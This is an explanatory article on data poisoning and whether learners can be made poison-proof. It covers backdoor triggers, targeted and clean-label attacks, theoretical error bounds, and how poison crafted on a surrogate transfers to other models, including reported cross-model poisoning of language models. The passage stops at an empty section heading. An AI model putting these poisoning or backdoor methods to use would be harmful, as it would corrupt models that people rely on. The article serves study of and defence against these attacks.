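# Can a machine learning model be made poison-proof? The argument from transfer attacks and the replies to it

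## What data poisoning is and what "poison-proof" could mean

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. An attacker adds, changes or removes training examples so that the trained model misbehaves, either generally or only in cases the attacker targets. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first known example to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008.

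Attacks outside the laboratory are rarer because the attacker needs some control over training, but they do happen. Microsoft released a chatbot named Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down in less than a day, after users poisoned it with their messages. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a case in which someone submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a threat-intelligence service, so that its classifier would mislabel that family. All of these systems kept learning from incoming data after release, so the attackers could add to the training data.

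Whether a learning algorithm can be made immune to data poisoning depends on what "immune" means, which is easier to define once the mechanics of poisoning are clear.

### How poison gets into a model

Take a spam filter. Its training set holds $n$ examples, each of them an input $x_i$ (an email) with a label $y_i$ (spam or legitimate). The model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, the parameters $w$. A loss function $\ell$ measures how badly the model's answer on one example misses the label, and training looks for the parameters that make the average loss small. In the notation of Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, that average is

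$$L(\mathcal{D}, w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(y_i, x_i, w).$$

Most training procedures minimise the loss step by step. Each step computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to $w$ lowers the loss fastest, and moves $w$ a little that way.

Nothing in this procedure separates an honest example from a planted one. If a share $\eta$ of the training set is poison, the average splits into two parts:

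$$L(w) = (1-\eta)\,L_{\text{honest}}(w) + \eta\,L_{\text{poison}}(w).$$

Training minimises the sum of the losses on all the examples, so the finished model is a compromise between what the honest data support and what the attacker planted. A crude attacker attaches wrong labels to some examples. A more careful one solves a two-layer optimisation problem. The inner layer is the victim's training run, and the outer layer adjusts the poison to maximise the harm the resulting model does. Demontis and colleagues point out that this makes poison harder to design than an evasion attack, because the poisoner has to work out how the trained model will change as the poison changes. An evasion attack only alters the inputs to a finished model.

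Checking the data by hand is rarely an option. *Just How Toxic Is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) cites Open Images, with about 9 million samples, and Amazon Products, with about 233 million. Both were scraped from sources that may be insecure and are in many cases unknown.

### What attackers aim for

An availability attack lowers a model's overall accuracy. In the spam attack of 2008, the poison was spam emails containing long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. A filter that trains on these as spam learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks so much legitimate mail that its owner has to switch it off. Such attacks are effective but easy to detect, since anyone who monitors the model's accuracy will see it fall.

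A targeted attack is meant to cause an error on one chosen test example. Suppose a criminal wants a malware detector to classify one malicious program as harmless. If he can set labels, he adds several close copies of that program to the training data, labeled "harmless". The detector then gets this program wrong and nearly everything else right, so its overall accuracy doesn't reveal the attack.

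A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe a vision system that fails to identify any person wearing a shirt with a certain symbol on it. To plant this backdoor, the attacker adds the symbol to some of the training images and labels them wrongly, so the model learns to associate the symbol with the wrong answer. To trigger it, someone must then appear in front of the system wearing the shirt. Backdoors are unusual among poisoning attacks because the attacker must act twice, once on the training data and once when the model is in use.

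Clean-label poison consists of examples whose labels look correct to a human, and an attacker can use it for any of the aims above. It matters wherever the attacker supplies the data but somebody else labels it. Malware detection often works this way. Anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, and antivirus tools then assign the label, so the attacker can do damage only through the file's content. Researchers have used the term loosely, though. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that some attacks described as clean-label produced visibly spoiled images, including one of a cat that was no longer recognisable.

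### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

The poison budget is the amount of training data the attacker may alter, stated either as a number of examples or as a share of the training set, $\eta$. The two can give very different impressions, since a hundred poisoned examples make up 1% of a training set of 10,000 but 0.001% of a set of ten million.

Most of the literature measures poisoning by the share of the training set that is poisoned, but the share alone may not mean much. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held it at 1% and varied the size of the training set, the success of the attacks changed with no consistent trend. They concluded that fixing the percentage does not make attacks on sets of different sizes comparable. The number of poisoned samples is closer to a measure of the attacker's effort. Alina Oprea, a co-author of the NIST taxonomy, used a number in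 a NIST press release first issued in January 2024, saying that an attacker can mount a poisoning attack by controlling "a few dozen training samples", a very small percentage of the whole.

Some budgets also limit how much an attacker can change each example. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can only make limited changes to existing examples from attackers who can insert any data. A guarantee against the first kind does not cover the second, so a budget of "1%" is incomplete unless the kind of attacker is also specified.

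Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. Demontis and colleagues divide this knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features that represent each input, the learning algorithm with its loss function, and the parameters that training produces. A white-box attacker knows all four. A black-box attacker knows little, though definitions vary. Demontis and colleagues assume that this attacker knows the input features but not the training data or the type of model, and cannot query the model, while Vassilev and colleagues allow queries. Attackers whose knowledge falls between white-box and black-box are called grey-box.

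A black-box attacker can collect data similar to the victim's, train a surrogate model on it, design poison that works against the surrogate, and insert that poison into the victim's data. If the poison also works on the victim model, the attack has transferred. Transfer attacks are central to the sceptical case because they suggest that switching to another architecture, from a neural network to a random forest, for example, is no protection. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report poison that works across several language models, including GPT-4.1.

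White-box attackers are less realistic, but a proof should assume them because a guarantee that relies on the attacker's ignorance no longer holds once the attacker learns more. Sosnin and colleagues assume a white-box attacker for this reason.

### Three meanings of "poison-proof"

"Poison-proof" is not a standard technical term, and people who argue about whether it is achievable can easily have different things in mind.

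A learner is strictly poison-proof if no poison changes any of its predictions. This is trivial to achieve. A spam filter that delivers every message, whatever it saw in training, is strictly poison-proof, but it is useless because it never blocks spam.

Every strictly poison-proof learner also ignores its data in this way. Suppose that replacing a single example in a training set of a given size never changes any prediction. Then take any two training sets of that size, even two with no examples in common, and turn one into the other by swapping out one example at a time. No swap changes a prediction, so both sets must lead to the same model. If a learner does learn from its data, different data can lead to a different model, and an attacker who chooses the data can exploit that.

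Statisticians encountered the same degenerate case long ago. They measure an estimator's robustness by its breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted observations that can push its estimate arbitrarily far off. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes that an estimator that always returns the same constant has a breakdown point of 1, the highest possible, so such estimators must be excluded for comparisons of breakdown points to be meaningful. Likewise, the interesting question about poison-proofing concerns learners that are also accurate.

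In the bounded sense, a learner is poison-proof if the damage stays below a stated limit as long as the poison stays within a stated budget. The limit can apply to the overall loss. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, computes approximate upper bounds on that loss for a broad family of attacks. The limit can also apply to a single prediction, where a certificate proves that the prediction cannot change if the attacker alters no more than a set number of training examples. One way to get certificates is to train many models on different subsets of the data and take a majority vote, a method that *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) examines. The swapping argument does not rule out these guarantees, because it assumes a learner that resists replacement on every training set and for every input. A certificate covers only one prediction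 from one training set, and may be unavailable for the next.

In the practical sense, which is weaker still, a learner is poison-proof if known attackers fail with any resources they would be willing to spend. Vassilev and colleagues similarly describe testing before deployment as a way to raise the difficulty of an attack above would-be attackers' "threshold of effort or capability". *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) also looks beyond the model to the larger system around it and to managers' decisions about which risks to accept. For an organisation shipping a product, this may well be the most useful of the three senses. It is also the only one in which a model can stop being poison-proof without changing, because it depends on which attacks people know and what resources those attacks require. Vassilev and colleagues warn that new defences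 often look very strong and then quickly fail against attacks their designers had not foreseen.

### Eleven numbers

A small learning problem shows what a bounded guarantee looks like and what its limits are. Eleven sensors report the whole numbers from 45 to 55, and the task is to estimate the true value. Two possible estimates are the mean and the median, which is the sixth number in sorted order. Both are learners in the sense of the loss formula above, because the mean is the number $w$ that minimises the average squared distance to the data, and the median minimises the average absolute distance. Both equal 50 on the unpoisoned data.

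An attacker now takes over some of the sensors, starting with the lowest, and makes each of them report one million.

| Numbers replaced | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 90,955 | 51 |
| 5 | 454,574 | 55 |
| 6 | 545,479 | 1,000,000 |

By replacing a single number, the attacker can move the mean as far as he likes. The same replacement moves the median by only one. Five replacements can move the median to 55 but no further, because six of the original numbers remain and the middle value always falls within their range. A sixth replacement gives the attacker a majority, and he can then set the median to whatever he chooses. For $n = 2k+1$ numbers, *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) gives the share of bad data that the median tolerates as $k/n$, here 5/11, and the share that the mean tolerates as zero.

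So the median is poison-proof in the bounded sense, with a budget of five and a maximum error of five, but not in the strict sense, since even one replacement shifts it.

Even a cleverer estimate would fail with six poisoned numbers if it moves with the data, meaning that adding ten to every number adds ten to the answer. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* gives the reasoning for an even count, and a small change extends it to eleven. Suppose that in version A of the data the attacker adds a million to six of the numbers and leaves the other five alone, while in version B he leaves those six alone and subtracts a million from the other five. Version A is version B with a million added to every number, so the two answers differ by exactly a million. At least one of them must therefore be wildly wrong, which means that either six replacements break the estimate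 or five already do.

This bears on large models because the gradient in each training step is itself an average over training examples, with millions or billions of coordinates instead of one. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) builds on this to argue that training a large model securely is unlikely to be easier than estimating a mean securely. This is a plausibility argument, not a proof, but ordinary training does rely on the average, the less robust of the two estimates.

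### Who says it cannot be done

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also state the sceptical claim most bluntly, writing of the "fundamental impossibility" of building "arbitrarily accurate and secure machine learning models". They argue for a trade-off between accuracy and security, in which securing a model significantly reduces its accuracy. They tie this trade-off to models that learn from user-generated data, memorise much of it, and draw on users who differ widely from one another. Their argument relies on statistical lower bounds rather than transfer attacks. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) reports a similar result for classifiers, that every deterministic learner faces some attack that worsens its error by a stated factor.

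NIST's position is more guarded. Apostol Vassilev and colleagues write that fully robust systems "may be mathematically impossible without additional assumptions", so robustness may still be possible under some assumptions. The NIST press release says only that no foolproof method exists "as yet". In it, Vassilev says that anyone who claims to have solved the theoretical problems is "selling snake oil", but he is describing the state of the art, not claiming that the problems can't be solved.

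Sceptics hold that no accurate learner can be immune to poisoning, and some cite transfer attacks as evidence that changing the architecture will not help. Others answer that immunity is the wrong standard, because one can prove a limit on the damage for a fixed poisoning budget. A third group doubts the evidence, arguing that poison transferring from one model to another under favourable conditions does not establish a general law about all learning algorithms.

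## The case from learning theory that no algorithm is immune

Learning theorists began to study corrupted training data two decades before the first known poisoning attack. In 1984 Leslie Valiant introduced PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which is still the standard framework for such analysis, and in 1985 he studied malicious errors. Michael Kearns and Ming Li studied the same problem in a 1993 paper. The adversary in their paper can corrupt a share of the training examples however he likes, but he doesn't know which test example the model will face, so he can only try to raise its overall error.

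Even this weaker attacker can force some error on any learner. Suppose one newsletter makes up 1% of a company's email, so a training set of 100,000 emails contains 1,000 copies of it, all correctly labeled. The attacker adds 1,000 more copies with the opposite label. The training data is now the same whether the newsletter is spam and the attacker labeled it legitimate, or the reverse. A filter that always gives the newsletter the same label is wrong in one of these two cases, and it then misclassifies 1% of all email. A filter that picks the label at random misclassifies half of the copies on average. The attacker supplied 1,000 of the 101,000 training emails, just under 1%, so the error he can force is about as large as his share of the training data.

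### A game with a known target

A targeted attacker has an easier task. A loan applicant who can tamper with a bank's training data needs one wrong decision, on his own application, and can spend the whole budget on it. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, gave a general formal treatment of learning against such attackers. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, set the problem out as a game:

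1. The attacker selects a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over labeled examples.
2. A training sample $S$ of $n$ examples and one target example $(x, y)$ come independently from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker sees both and alters up to a share $\eta$ of $S$, which gives the poisoned sample $S'$.
4. The learner receives $S'$ and outputs a rule $\mathcal{A}(S')$ that assigns a label to every input.
5. The learner succeeds if $\mathcal{A}(S')(x) = y$ and fails otherwise.

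Theorems about this game measure the learner against a hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$, a fixed set of candidate rules, such as all the ways of dividing a plane in two with a straight line. In the realizable setting, some rule in $\mathcal{H}$ makes no errors on $\mathcal{D}$. The agnostic setting drops that assumption. Two readers may disagree about whether the same email is spam, and then no rule can be right every time, so the learner tries to do about as well as the best rule in the class. Its excess error is the amount by which it falls short:

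$$\text{excess} = \Pr[\mathcal{A}(S')(x) \neq y] \;-\; \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \Pr[h(x) \neq y].$$

If the best rule errs 20% of the time and the learner under attack errs 25% of the time, the excess error is 0.05.

The VC dimension $d$ measures how rich the class is. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules in $\mathcal{H}$ can label in every possible way. Straight lines can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen, so $d = 3$ for lines in the plane. For linear classifiers on $k$ numerical features, $d = k + 1$.

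The value of $d$ depends on the class of rules, not on the learner, which may output rules from outside the class. For example, $d = 10$ for both a random forest and a neural network that try to match the best linear rule on nine features.

### How much error the attacker can force

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* proved in 2022 that the optimal error in the realizable setting is of order $d\eta$. Three years later, Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the optimal excess error in the agnostic setting is of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$, up to logarithmic factors. Both papers prove a lower bound that no learner can beat on every distribution and an upper bound that some learner achieves on every distribution. With $d = 10$ and a budget of one example in a thousand, $d\eta$ is 0.01 and $\sqrt{d\eta}$ is 0.1, which correspond to errors of 1% and 10% if constants and logarithmic factors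 are ignored.

| Setting | Rate before constants | Proven floor | Proven ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realizable (error) | $d\eta = 0.01$ | 0.0003 | 0.42 |
| Agnostic (excess error) | $\sqrt{d\eta} = 0.1$ | 0.003 | none (the formula gives 20) |

In the realizable case, the lower bound on the forced error is $d\eta/32$, capped at 1/100, and the upper bound is $42d\eta$. When $d\eta = 0.01$, the error could therefore be anywhere between 0.03% and 42%. In the agnostic case, the upper bound is $36\sqrt{d\eta}\,\log(e/d\eta)$, which for $d = 10$ falls below 1 only when the attacker controls fewer than about four examples in ten million. Neither paper optimizes the constants, so the results establish how the error scales. To cut the forced error by a factor of ten, a defender has to shrink the attacker's share of the data by a factor of ten in the realizable case and roughly a hundred in the agnostic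 case.

The lower bound in the realizable case comes from rare inputs. Suppose there are ten inputs, one very common and the other nine each with probability $\eta/2$, or 0.0005. In a sample of 100,000, each rare input appears about 50 times, and the attacker may alter 100 examples. If the target is a rare input, the attacker can usually relabel every copy of it. A learner that fits the labels then gets the target wrong, and one that ignores them can only guess, so it is wrong half the time. Together the rare inputs make up $9\eta/2$ of the distribution, which gives the bound its factor of $d$. An attacker who didn't know the target could relabel all the copies of only about two of the nine rare inputs.

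The ceiling comes from a learner that splits the 100,000 examples into 700 blocks of about 143, trains one model on each block, and lets the models vote. Altering 100 examples affects at most 100 models, so the vote can go wrong only on inputs where many of the unaffected models are also wrong. There aren't many such inputs if each model is reasonably accurate. A model trained on 143 clean examples errs at most about 7% of the time when $d = 10$, and the proof multiplies this by six to get the ceiling of 42%.

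These rates assume that the attacker's share of the data stays fixed as the data grow. Gao and colleagues showed that if the attacker's budget grows more slowly than the data, every class that is learnable without poison in the realizable setting remains learnable. For example, an attacker whose budget is the square root of the sample size can alter 100 examples in 10,000 (1%) but only 1,000 in a million (0.1%). The same paper found that an attacker with a fixed share can potentially drive the expected loss on linear classifiers to one. The later upper bound of $42d\eta$ narrows that finding, since an attacker can push a well-chosen learner's loss to one only with a share at least on the order of $1/(42d)$, about 0.24% for $d = 10$.

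### The poisoned coin

The square root in the agnostic rate comes from the problem of predicting a biased coin. If readers disagree about whether a newsletter is spam, so that each copy is labeled "spam" with probability $p$ and nothing in the email helps predict the label, then learning to classify it amounts to predicting the coin's toss. The class contains two rules, "always heads" and "always tails", so $d = 1$.

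The attacker chooses the coin's bias $p$, the probability of heads. The learner will see 1,000 tosses and must then guess one more toss, the target. The attacker sees all of them first and may alter ten of the 1,000, so $\eta = 0.01$ and $\sqrt{\eta} = 0.1$. Someone who knew $p$ would always guess the more likely side and be wrong with probability $\min(p, 1-p)$.

Let $F(p)$ be the probability that the learner answers "heads" after seeing unaltered tosses of a coin with bias $p$. An accurate learner should nearly always answer heads when $p = 0.6$ and hardly ever when $p = 0.4$. If it answers wrongly more than 10% of the time at either value, its average excess error there is above 0.02 even without poisoning, because each wrong answer raises the error rate from 0.4 to 0.6.

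If it does meet that standard, $F$ climbs by at least 0.8 between $p = 0.4$ and $p = 0.6$. If we divide this interval into ten steps of width 0.02, $F$ climbs by at least 0.08 per step on average, so it must climb by at least that much on some step. The attacker finds this step and chooses a coin whose bias $p^*$ lies in the middle of it.

If the target toss is heads, the attacker turns about ten randomly chosen heads into tails, so the sample looks like one from a coin with bias $p^* - 0.01$. If the target is tails, he turns about ten tails into heads, so the sample looks like one with bias $p^* + 0.01$. The learner can't tell an altered sample from a genuine sample of the neighbouring coin. It therefore answers "heads" more often when the right answer is tails than when it is heads, and the gap is at least 0.08. The excess error is at least half the gap, or 0.04. For instance, if $p^*$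 is 0.50, the error rises from 0.50 to at least 0.54.

So an accurate learner has to switch its answer somewhere, and the attacker targets that point. With a general budget, the interval has width $2\sqrt{\eta}$ and contains about $1/\sqrt{\eta}$ steps of width $2\eta$, so $F$ rises by order $\sqrt{\eta}$ on one of them.

These numbers are illustrative, because the number of tosses the attacker has to alter varies around ten and sometimes exceeds his budget. The formal proof allows for this by having him aim for a smaller shift. At $\eta = 0.01$, the proof requires about 3,900 tosses and guarantees an excess error of 0.003.

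Chornomaz and colleagues extend the argument from one coin to $d$ coins by letting the attacker concentrate on whichever coin the target belongs to. With ten coins and 100,000 tosses, each coin accounts for about 10,000 tosses, so a budget of 0.1% of all the data (100 tosses) is about 1% of the tosses of any single coin. The result is the one-coin game with $\eta$ replaced by $d\eta$. A learner might, however, infer the target coin's bias from the other nine coins. To prevent this, the proof has the attacker draw each bias independently at random from a distribution that is hard for every learner.

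Collecting more data does not solve the problem if the attacker's share stays the same. For any learner, there is a fixed distribution on which the excess error is at least of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$ at infinitely many sample sizes.

### Why a deterministic learner does worse

A deterministic learner always gives the same answer to the same data. The obvious one for the coin game is a majority vote over all the tosses. If the coin is fair, the number of heads in 1,000 tosses typically differs from 500 by about 16, so an attacker who can alter ten tosses can often change the majority. The learner's error is then about 74%, against 50% without poison. With 10,000 tosses, the typical deviation is 50, but an attacker who can still alter 1% of the tosses can change 100, and the error rises to about 98%. More data increases the error because random variation grows with the square root of the number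 of tosses, while the number the attacker can alter grows in proportion to it.

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* shows that no other deterministic rule is immune. Such a rule must answer "tails" when all the tosses are tails and "heads" when all are heads, or else it fails completely on a coin that only lands one way. The probability that it answers "heads" is a polynomial in the coin's bias $p$, hence continuous, so it equals one half at some bias $q$. The attacker picks a coin with that bias. A theorem by Michel Talagrand implies that if an answer has probability one half, the probability of drawing a sample that cannot be changed to give that answer by altering $b$ tosses is at most $2e^{-b^2/n}$. With $b = 3\sqrt{n}$ this is less than 0.03%, so an attacker who sees the target can almost always produce the wrong answer by altering only $3\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ tosses.

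The learner's error is then close to 1. The best rule's error is at most one half, because always giving the more common of the two answers is right at least half the time, so the attacker has at least doubled the best achievable error. When that error is near one half, doubling it makes the learner wrong nearly always, which is worse than guessing.

The formal version of this attack needs more than ten alterations in 1,000 tosses. Its bound is about 146, or 15%, though for a million tosses it is only about 6,400, or 0.6%. Deterministic learners are also much less vulnerable when the best rule is nearly perfect. The same paper constructs such a learner whose error is at most a constant times the best achievable error, plus a term of order $d\eta$.

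### Randomness that the attacker can see

In the coin game, a learner can do much better by taking a majority vote over a small random subsample of about $1/\eta$ tosses, or 100 tosses when $\eta = 0.01$. If the attacker has altered 1% of the data, the subsample contains one altered toss on average, and one toss matters only when the vote is nearly tied. On a fair coin the error is about 58%, compared with 74% for a vote over all 1,000 tosses, and it stays near 58% however long the full record is. Because 100 tosses give less information about the coin than 1,000 do, using the subsample increases the error when there is no poison, but by at most about 0.02 for a subsample of 100.

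Subsampling alone does not give the optimal rate for richer classes, because other learning methods may change their output a lot when a few examples change. The learner that achieves the optimal rate chooses each rule $h$ with probability proportional to $e^{-tL_S(h)}$, where $L_S(h)$ is the share of training examples that $h$ gets wrong and $t$ controls how strongly the choice favours accurate rules. This method comes from differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single record. Altering a share $\eta$ of the data changes each $L_S(h)$ by at most $\eta$, so the probability of choosing any rule changes by a factor of at most $e^{2t\eta}$. For the two rules of the coin game, with the proof's value of $t$, this factor is 1.18, so a small amount of poison shifts the odds slightly instead of reversing the answer.

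Chornomaz and colleagues proved that this can still work when the attacker knows the random numbers, even though fixing those numbers makes the learner deterministic, and the last section showed how badly deterministic learners do. Suppose a randomized learner would answer "heads" with probability 0.50 on the clean data, and the attacker's alterations can move this to anything between 0.42 and 0.58. A second learner draws one random number $r$ between 0 and 1 and shows it to the attacker. It then works out the first learner's probability of answering "heads" on the altered data, and answers "heads" exactly when $r$ is no larger than that probability. If the target is heads, the attacker lowers the probability to 0.42. The attack succeeds if $r$ is above 0.42, which happens 58% of the time. It would also succeed 58% of the time against the first learner, whose random choice the attacker could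 not see.

This is because the attacker must choose the coin before $r$ is drawn. To defeat a deterministic learner, the attacker chooses a coin exactly at the learner's switching point, but here $r$ determines that point.

### Poison with correct labels

In the attacks so far, the attacker could choose any label. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who can add only correctly labeled examples, but as many as he wants. In the realizable setting, he can't much raise the overall error of a rule that fits all the data, because the added labels are all correct, but he can still cause specific errors.

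Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the correct label is always "negative". A badly designed learner might find the longest gap between the negative examples and label everything inside it "positive". To make it misclassify a chosen number, the attacker fills the other gaps with correctly labeled negatives until the gap around that number is the longest. Every number outside the training set is open to this attack. Another learner also labels a single interval "positive", but it picks the shortest one that covers the positive examples it has seen. For this learner, the share of inputs open to attack is no larger than its ordinary error.

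In two or more dimensions, if the data can come arbitrarily close to the boundary between the two classes, no learner of linear classifiers can make the share of attackable inputs arbitrarily small, no matter how many examples it has. Robust learning is possible if there is a margin, an empty strip of width related to $\gamma$ on either side of the boundary, but the sufficient number of examples is of order $k(2/\gamma)^k\log(2/\gamma)$ in $k$ dimensions. With $\gamma = 0.1$, that is about 2,400 examples in two dimensions and 300 trillion in ten, before constants. Blum and colleagues also proved that exponential growth is unavoidable. The support vector machine, a standard method that places the boundary as far as possible from both classes, needs exponentially many examples even with a large margin and a single poisoned example.

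An attacker limited to $t$ added examples is easier to handle. For any class of VC dimension $d$, about $dt/\varepsilon$ clean examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to keep the attackable share below $\varepsilon$, and some classes need that many. With $n$ clean examples, the attackable share is of order $dt/n$, which is $d\eta$ again, so for some classes even perfect label-checking would not improve the rate.

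Other classes can be learned despite any amount of correctly labeled poison. These include all classes of VC dimension 1 and all classes in which the overlap of two positive regions is also the positive region of some rule in the class. Axis-aligned rectangles are an example of the second kind. If a learner outputs the smallest rectangle around the positive examples, more correctly labeled examples never make it less accurate. A claim that no algorithm is immune must therefore specify the attacker, because an attacker who can add only correctly labeled examples cannot harm such learners.

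### Models that keep learning

These results all concern a single round of training. Systems such as the Tay chatbot keep learning after release, so an attacker gets repeated chances to poison them. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analysed a model that trains on a sequence of tasks, each with its own data set. They considered methods that fit the new task while penalising changes to the previous parameters, and asked whether the model's loss, averaged over the data it is meant to handle, can still approach the best possible value.

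Whether these methods are guaranteed to converge depends heavily on how often the attacker poisons a task. If he poisons a fixed share of all the tasks and consistently pushes the data in one direction, then on some problems no method of this type is guaranteed to converge, even if each change is limited in size. Much as in the coin argument, a steady push looks the same as a genuine change in the data, so a penalty strong enough to block one also blocks the other. Changes that average out to zero have the same effect if their permitted size grows at least in proportion to the number of tasks.

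If the attacker strikes only a limited number of times, the model can recover, however large the changes. Detecting these attacks is difficult because a large jump in the parameters might come from a poisoned task or from an honest task correcting the damage from earlier poison. Hu and Duan compare the two latest updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them, and then reject suspicious tasks. Frequent attacks are also manageable if they are bounded and average out to zero. The theorem's limits apply only to methods that penalize parameter changes, not to those that store old examples and train on them again.

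### What the bounds rule out

The lower bounds on error of order $d\eta$ and $\sqrt{d\eta}$ hold for every learner. Their proofs assume only that the learner turns a data set into predictions, so the bounds apply to any new architecture. They refute the claim that some useful learner is strictly poison-proof. They also give a minimum amount of error, whereas the swapping argument of the previous section showed only that some prediction must change.

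These results concern the worst distribution for each learner, but a real attacker seldom gets to choose the distribution. Suppose the majority-vote learner is predicting a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. About 900 of 1,000 tosses are heads, so the attacker would have to alter about 400 of them to change the learner's answer. Ten alterations would leave the answer unchanged and the error at the unavoidable 10%. The rare-input attack depends on the distribution in the same way. If ten inputs each made up a tenth of the 100,000 examples, and all the honest labels were correct, each input would have 10,000 correct labels, and 100 alterations could not change the majority label for any of them.

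The game also lets the attacker see the full sample and the target. This is a generous assumption, but the agnostic lower bound doesn't need all of it. In the coin proof, the attacker uses only the target's label and his knowledge of where the learner switches its prediction, and he picks the tosses to alter at random. He mainly needs a case that is already close to undecided, and an attacker who can choose among many possible targets may well find one.

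Every architecture is subject to the same lower bound on vulnerability, but on ordinary data some may exceed it by much more than others. Gao and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour classifiers, logistic regression and two types of neural network against targeted poisoning on real data sets. The methods with higher ordinary accuracy, such as convolutional networks, tended to be more vulnerable, and two common techniques against overfitting did not help. Gao and colleagues suggest that models which memorise their data may be easier to mislead about a particular example.

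Guarantees in the bounded sense are still possible, and the same papers contain some. The forced error goes to zero as the attacker's budget does. The upper bound of $42d\eta$ on the voting learner's error is also a guarantee of this kind, though a weak one for rich classes. At $d = 1{,}000$, the bound is below 100% only if the attacker controls less than about 0.0024% of the data.

The theorems also leave open whether one set of poisoned data can harm many learners. They provide an attack for each learner, and the attacker may tailor both the distribution and the poison to that learner. Relabelling every copy of a rare input comes close to a universal attack, since any learner that fits its training labels will get that input wrong. In general, though, the claim that one poisoned data set works across architectures is stronger than what the theorems prove, and the evidence for it has to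 come from transfer experiments.

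## The argument from transfer attacks

The argument that one poisoned data set can harm many models, including models the attacker has never seen, goes like this:

1. An attacker can design effective poison without knowing the victim model, by working on a surrogate.
2. Models that do the same task well learn similar structure from the data.
3. Poison that exploits this shared structure harms many of those models.
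4. So changing a model's architecture does not make it immune to poisoning.

The first three statements are empirical, and the second could be false. Suppose two spam filters are equally accurate, but one classifies emails by their words and the other by the sender's address. Poison that links ordinary words to spam would ruin the first filter but barely affect the second. Only experiments can show whether real models differ this much.

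A single case of poison crossing from a neural network to a random forest refutes the claim that forests are immune because they work differently from neural networks. Successful transfers cannot prove the far stronger conclusion that no possible architecture is immune, because they cover only the models that somebody tested. Transfer experiments do bear on the practical sense of "poison-proof", because they test whether an attacker who knows little about the victim model can still do damage on ordinary data.

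### Why poison designed on one model can harm another

Demontis and colleagues worked out a mechanism for availability attacks. For example, an attacker might add one image to the training set and be able to adjust its pixels. To solve the two-layer problem of poisoning, he would train the surrogate on the clean data plus this image, measure the surrogate's loss on a validation set of separate clean images, and change the pixels to raise that loss.

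Retraining after every small change to every pixel would take far too long, but with a smooth model the attacker can calculate the effect of each change instead. Training ends at parameters where the slope of the training loss is zero. If the attacker brightens one pixel slightly, the slope at those parameters is no longer quite zero, and he can calculate how far the parameters must shift to make it zero again. From that shift, he can work out how the validation loss will change. Repeating the calculation for all the pixels gives the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the poison, which is the direction in which to change the image.

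The attacker can compute this gradient only for his surrogate. The harm to the victim depends on the victim's own gradient, and for small changes a straight-line approximation gives

$$\text{added loss} \approx \varepsilon \times \lVert g_{\text{victim}}\rVert \times \cos\theta.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change to the poison, $\lVert g_{\text{victim}}\rVert$ is the length of the victim's gradient, and $\theta$ is the angle between the victim's gradient and the surrogate's. If $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the victim's gradient has length 4 and $\cos\theta = 0.6$, the poison adds $0.5 \times 4 \times 0.6 = 1.2$ to the victim's loss. An attacker with full knowledge would follow the victim's gradient, so $\cos\theta$ would be 1 and the added loss would be 2.0. The attack based on the surrogate therefore adds 40% less loss.

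The premise about shared structure enters through the cosine. An image of a handwritten digit in the usual test set has 784 pixels, and two unrelated directions in 784 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.04, positive or negative. If the two models had nothing in common, the poison in the example would change the victim's loss by about 0.07 and would be as likely to help the victim as to harm it. A cosine of 0.6 requires the two models to respond to largely the same features of the data.

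Demontis and colleagues derive three measures from this analysis. The first is gradient size, which depends only on the victim model. A model with large gradients reacts strongly to small changes in the poison. Gradients tend to be smaller in models with stronger regularisation, the penalty on large parameters that pushes training towards simpler functions. Gradient size is comparable only between versions of the same learning algorithm, so a support vector machine with larger gradients than a neural network is not necessarily easier to poison.

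Gradient alignment is the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's. Because it compares two models, it can rank surrogates for a given victim. The attacker can't measure it because he doesn't have the victim, but a defender can compute it without running any attack to see how exposed a model is to various surrogates.

The third measure, loss variability, is how much the surrogate's loss at a given point changes when the surrogate trains on a fresh sample of similar data. An attacker who climbs a bumpy loss surface may stop on a bump that exists only because of the particular examples in his sample. The victim model trained on different examples, so its surface may have no bump there.

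The straight-line approximation describes the loss well only for small changes or for models with little curvature. It also assumes that the victim has a gradient, which a random forest lacks, so the mechanism gives no reason to expect transfer to a forest.

### Digits and faces

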